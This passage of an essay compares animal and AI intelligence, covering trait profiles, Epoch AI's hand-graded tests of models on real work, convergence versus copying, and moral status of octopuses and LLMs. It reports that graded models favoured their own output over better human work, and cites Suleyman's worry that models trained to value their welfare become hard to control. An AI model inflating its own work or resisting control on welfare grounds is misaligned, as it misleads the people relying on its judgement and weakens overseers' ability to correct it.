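"No fair test" means that the answer is unknown or that the question makes no sense, so it differs from a zero, which would mean that the crow tried and failed. The filled cells in a row often come from different tests, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better at analogies than a hooded crow. The crow column also combines three species, and no single bird is known to do everything listed there.

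The last row comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar total scores can therefore perform differently on a particular set of tasks.

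Epoch AI's graders found that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. These results don't show that the models are worse than people in general, because they compare AI with specialists, and most adults wouldn't meet that standard either.

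In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) in effect use a short profile of traits. They argue that the greatest human achievements need four things besides language: invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They say many animals have all four to some degree, so human intelligence doesn't differ from theirs in kind. Chatbots lack a body and apparently lack awareness. A yes-or-no list can't show how large the differences are, because it treats a crow's inference and a physicist's as the same entry.

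Profiles still depend on human judgement, because people choose the rows. Someone also has to weight the abilities before a manager can use a profile to choose a system, but the weights can be set separately for each job. If one system is ahead in every row, it can be ranked higher overall without any weights. Nothing in the table comes close to that, because crows and LLM agents are hardly ever tested on the same thing.

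### Where a likeness comes from

Suppose that two entries in a row do match. What follows depends on why the two are alike.

Chimpanzees and people share an ancestor that lived perhaps six or seven million years ago. When they solve a problem the same way, they probably inherited the method from that ancestor, because otherwise evolution would have had to produce it twice in a short time.

The last common ancestor of crows and people lived more than 300 million years ago and almost certainly didn't make tools. Crows and apes must therefore have developed that skill separately, as birds and bats developed wings. Biologists call this convergence. Convergence is better evidence about what causes an ability than about whether crows and apes think alike, since their brains are organised differently. If the same ability appears in distant branches of the family tree, researchers can look for what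 those species' lives have in common. Bräuer and colleagues recommend studying animals for this reason, among others.

LLMs are like people because developers trained them on what people wrote. If two students who have never met hand in exam papers with the same unusual mistakes, they probably reasoned in the same way, but if one had the other's paper, the match is almost no evidence about their reasoning. An LLM has had access to a huge amount of human writing, so copying is always a possible explanation when its answers match people's.

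The likeness may still go deeper than copying, but the likeness alone isn't enough to establish that. Better evidence comes from problems whose answers nobody had written down, or from networks trained without human text. The new proof in geometry is good evidence that a model can do mathematics, but a model's remark about how hard the proof was is poor evidence that it found the proof hard.

### Intelligence and moral claims

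Many people think that more intelligent animals deserve kinder treatment, so a ranking could have practical consequences. A ranking by human-like language would put any current LLM far above an octopus, which has no language. Many ethicists would say that this ranks the wrong thing. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer, and philosophers such as Peter Singer have built on that. By this standard, the octopus has a better-supported claim to kind treatment than the LLM. In 2021 Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a place where they had received a painful injection, tended the injured spot, and came to prefer a place where they had received a local anaesthetic. An LLM could have learned to type "that hurts" from human writing, but octopuses can't have learned these behaviours that way.

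Uncertainty about LLMs has already affected policy at one company. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which took effect on November 12. The ban applies only to extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, Business Standard reported that month in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*.

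Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he also called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" because training them to believe that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. Neither objection depends on how intelligent the models are. Whether models suffer is a factual question that nobody knows how to settle. The worry about control could be right even if they do suffer, and it applies more to what developers teach models about themselves than to a rule about how customers behave.
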